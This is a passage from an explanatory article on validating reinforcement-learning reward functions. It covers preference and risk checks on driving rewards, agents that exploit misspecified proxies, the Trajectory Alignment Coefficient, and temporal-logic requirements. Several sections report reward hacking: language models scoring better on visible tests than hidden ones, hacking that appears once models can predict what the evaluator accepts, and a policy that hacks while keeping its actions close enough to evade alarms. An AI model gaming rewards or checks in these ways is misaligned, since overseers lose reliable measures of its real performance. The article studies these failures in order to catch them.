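| Unsafe shaping | Points for how to drive, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of for outcomes |
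| Preference order | Two drives that the reward puts in the wrong order |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes the reward accepts per successful trip |
| Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that earns extra reward |
| Missing outcomes | For example, passenger comfort |
| Redundant outcomes | For example, a collision penalty and a repair bill for the same dent |
| Trial and error | Edits made to improve an algorithm's results |
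| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, step length or rule for ending an episode |

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these closely, and none of the eight explained which part of the reward was shaping and which was the real objective.

The preference check takes about a minute. For driving, it compares a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that stays parked. The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 times the collision damage, which was measured from 0 to 1. On a one-kilometre route, the crashed car gets about 500 points for progress and loses at most 0.00002 for damage, while the parked car gets 0. Seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could evaluate this way gave the crash a higher score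 than staying parked.

The risk check is for rewards that pass. It finds the success rate $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

In Knox and colleagues' example, the return is −10 for a crash, −5 for staying parked and 10 for a successful trip. Driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when the probability of a successful trip is $p = 0.25$, so the reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than one trip for every three crashes. If the route is a kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, that threshold is one crash every 0.83 km. Of the two rewards that passed the preference check, even the stricter one would favour driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17.

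These are rough estimates, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. In practice, an agent that drives badly at first may respond to a realistic collision penalty by learning never to leave its parking space. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues recommend starting with a better policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the final reward includes the full penalty.

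### Bad rewards that weak agents hide

Checking a reward function by hand finds only the bad outcomes that the designer thinks to compare. Training can reveal others, but only if the agent learns well enough to find them. In the grid world with a checkpoint bonus of 2, walking straight to the goal returns 7, while visiting the checkpoint eight times first returns 15. If training stops before the agent discovers that repeated visits earn more, the designer sees a sensible agent and keeps the reward function.

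In 2022, Pan and colleagues made agents more capable while keeping the misspecified, or proxy, reward fixed. They enlarged the networks, trained for longer, allowed more precise actions and supplied better observations. In Riverraid, where the proxy didn't penalise jerky movement enough, the true reward rose with training and then fell, so a designer who stopped early would have seen only the rise. In traffic, finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered the true one.

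Some changes were abrupt. In the epidemic simulation, the proxy counted health and economic costs but ignored political ones. Larger networks began to impose restrictions much earlier, before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues note that the public might not tolerate strict rules with so little visible illness. A designer could not have predicted the switch from the smaller network's behaviour. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they used for tuning, which would make trial and error especially prone to missing such a switch.

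Pan and colleagues also tried to build automatic alarms that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each alarm scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, where 50% is guessing. *Correlated Proxies* later reused the glucose simulation and found that a policy could hack the reward while keeping its actions close to a trusted policy's. Differences in the states the policies visited were a better sign of hacking. This gives someone using a visual tool a reason to compare the states two policies visit as well as their actions.

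Those networks were small and learned a single task. Later results with language models are mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked a flawed reward at a rate of only 0.08, and substantial hacking appeared only in models that could predict what the evaluator would accept. This fits the older pattern, but *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although even the strongest had a gap.

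Task difficulty may explain part of this. A more capable model can solve more problems honestly, so it needs exploits less often. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models and found that most hacked more as tasks got harder. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hacking declined among Anthropic's newer reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had only moved to harder tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training and prompts. A designer can avoid this problem by training the same agent on one reward for much longer.

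### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

Longer training is expensive, and it still tests the reward through one agent. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient tests it with no agent at all. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani and colleagues ask a person to rank a set of behaviours, calculate each behaviour's return, and compare the two orders. Unlike EPIC, this requires no reference reward. A behaviour can be a single rollout or a mixture of rollouts with given probabilities. The coefficient is

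$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a successful drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, which gives a rank correlation of $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. This looks respectable even though the reversed pair concerns whether to put a dangerous car on the road, because the coefficient counts all reversals equally. A designer should therefore also check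 which pairs are reversed.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the 4-by-4 version of Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 rollouts, with videos, and then chose between pairs of reward functions.

| Information shown | Chose the reward that trained better agents |
|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% |
| With the coefficient | 93% |
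| With the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% |

People also took about half as long with the coefficient, but that difference wasn't statistically significant and didn't include the time needed to produce a ranking. More importantly, the researchers generated the ranking from the task score instead of having a human expert rank the rollouts, and they used the same score to decide which reward was better. A real expert would make mistakes, so the coefficient would probably be less reliable.

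*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a study closer to real design work. One of its authors picked the better landing in each of 148 pairs of Lunar Lander clips. Eleven practitioners then used 15 of those pairs to tune eight reward weights. All of them could see each clip's return under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it.

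The difference was significant, but the groups were very small. The standard error for the five people without the coefficient was also 20 percentage points, which is what one perfect reward and four complete failures would produce. Tuning was laborious either way, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

This method can overfit the reward to the pairs on display, though not to a learning algorithm, since nobody trains an agent while tuning. With eight weights and 15 pairs, someone may find settings that rank every pair correctly for the wrong reasons. Keeping some ranked pairs hidden until the end would catch this. The set also has to include varied behaviour, which Muslimani and colleagues get from agents partly trained on different rewards. If no clip shows a soccer player vibrating beside the ball, a reward that favours vibrating can score a perfect 1.

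### Writing requirements down

Sometimes a designer can state what must happen without being able to rank whole behaviours. Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang (2025), in *RLRom*, present a tool that checks rollouts against requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that depend on time. For a pole balanced on a cart, they write a requirement equivalent to

$$\Diamond_{[0,400]}\,\Box_{[0,100]}\,\big(|\theta| < \epsilon\big)$$

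where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\epsilon$ a small limit. The diamond means "at some time within" and the box means "throughout". So at some point in the first 400 steps, the pole must begin a stretch of 100 steps in which it stays nearly upright.

The tool also calculates by how much a rollout meets or misses a requirement. Suppose the designer of a soccer agent requires the ball to move at least 2 metres in every ten-second period, and it moves 5, 3 and 0.1 metres in three periods. The margins are 3, 1 and −1.9 metres. Because the requirement applies to every period, the result is the lowest margin, −1.9. An agent that vibrates beside the ball would fail this requirement immediately, however high its reward.

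RLRom plots the margin by which a rollout meets each requirement over time, next to the reward. In a highway example, the car followed too closely for several steps, so the safe-distance margin turned negative, and the reward was also low. A reward designer learns more from cases where a rollout breaks a requirement but still earns a high reward.

Requirements have loopholes too. An agent could satisfy the formula above by balancing the pole for 100 steps and then dropping it. Gómez-Ruiz and colleagues warn that agents trained to satisfy such requirements may do so in unexpected and undesirable ways, and they treat requirements as open to revision, like the rest of the design. RLRom can add the margins to the reward, but a requirement used in the reward is no longer an independent check. A designer could train on some requirements and keep others only for testing. The paper includes no user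 study, so we don't know how often designers write requirements that catch faults they would otherwise have missed.

### Held-out situations, other algorithms and rare events

In Hungry Thirsty, the software picked one of 12 layouts at random for each new agent. Four of these put the food and water in opposite corners. A participant who trained only one agent on a final reward therefore had a two-in-three chance of never seeing that reward tested in such a layout. Testing all 12 would have been easy. For larger problems, a designer can set aside some starting states, maps or weather conditions before tuning begins and test the reward on them only once it seems finished. If a failure in one of these cases leads the designer to edit the reward again, the cases are no longer held out, and the next version needs new ones.

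A designer can train a second policy with a different algorithm and compare the two policies' returns. If two quite different algorithms both produce an agent that keeps drinking at the water and goes hungry, the reward is more likely to be at fault than the algorithms. If only one algorithm does, and its hungry agent earns a higher return than the other agent, the reward is wrong, and the agent that appears to behave well has failed to optimise it.

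Rare events need a different approach, because random rollouts seldom contain them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards. It considers the manual checks by Knox and colleagues impractical for complex traffic, and proposes starting from software that generates critical scenarios. One way to generate them is to use temporal logic in a search that varies the other cars' behaviour to make the safety margin as small as possible, which steers towards near misses. This shows what the agent does in a dangerous situation, but not how often the situation arises, which the designer also needs to know to judge the overall risk.

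### Errors that no display can show

All of these tests run on some model of the world, so no chart, clip or requirement can include an outcome that the simulator doesn't represent. The wildfire policy of letting everything burn scored well partly because burnt houses didn't count, and a display of timber and costs would not have shown them. A surrogate has further omissions, such as fires larger than any in its database.

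*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot that encounters lava, which its designer never considered. The robot's reward depends on a terrain classifier whose output on lava is meaningless, so the reward there is arbitrary and the robot may drive into it. Every rollout in a simulator without lava would have looked fine. The paper treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a complete statement of it.

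Designers miss other errors because they don't ask the people affected. In Pan and colleagues' glucose simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The treatment was better for the patient's health but cost more overall, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Pan and colleagues judged the reward from the perspective of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. A well-insured patient could look at the same rollouts and see nothing wrong with the reward.

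Knox and colleagues include passengers, cyclists, pedestrians, nearby residents, regulators and manufacturers among the people affected by a driving reward, and expect their preferences to vary by region. The same reward can have a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 1 with a manufacturer's ranking and a much lower one with a cyclist's. Calculating the coefficient separately for each group would at least reveal the conflict, but it requires collecting rankings from every group first.
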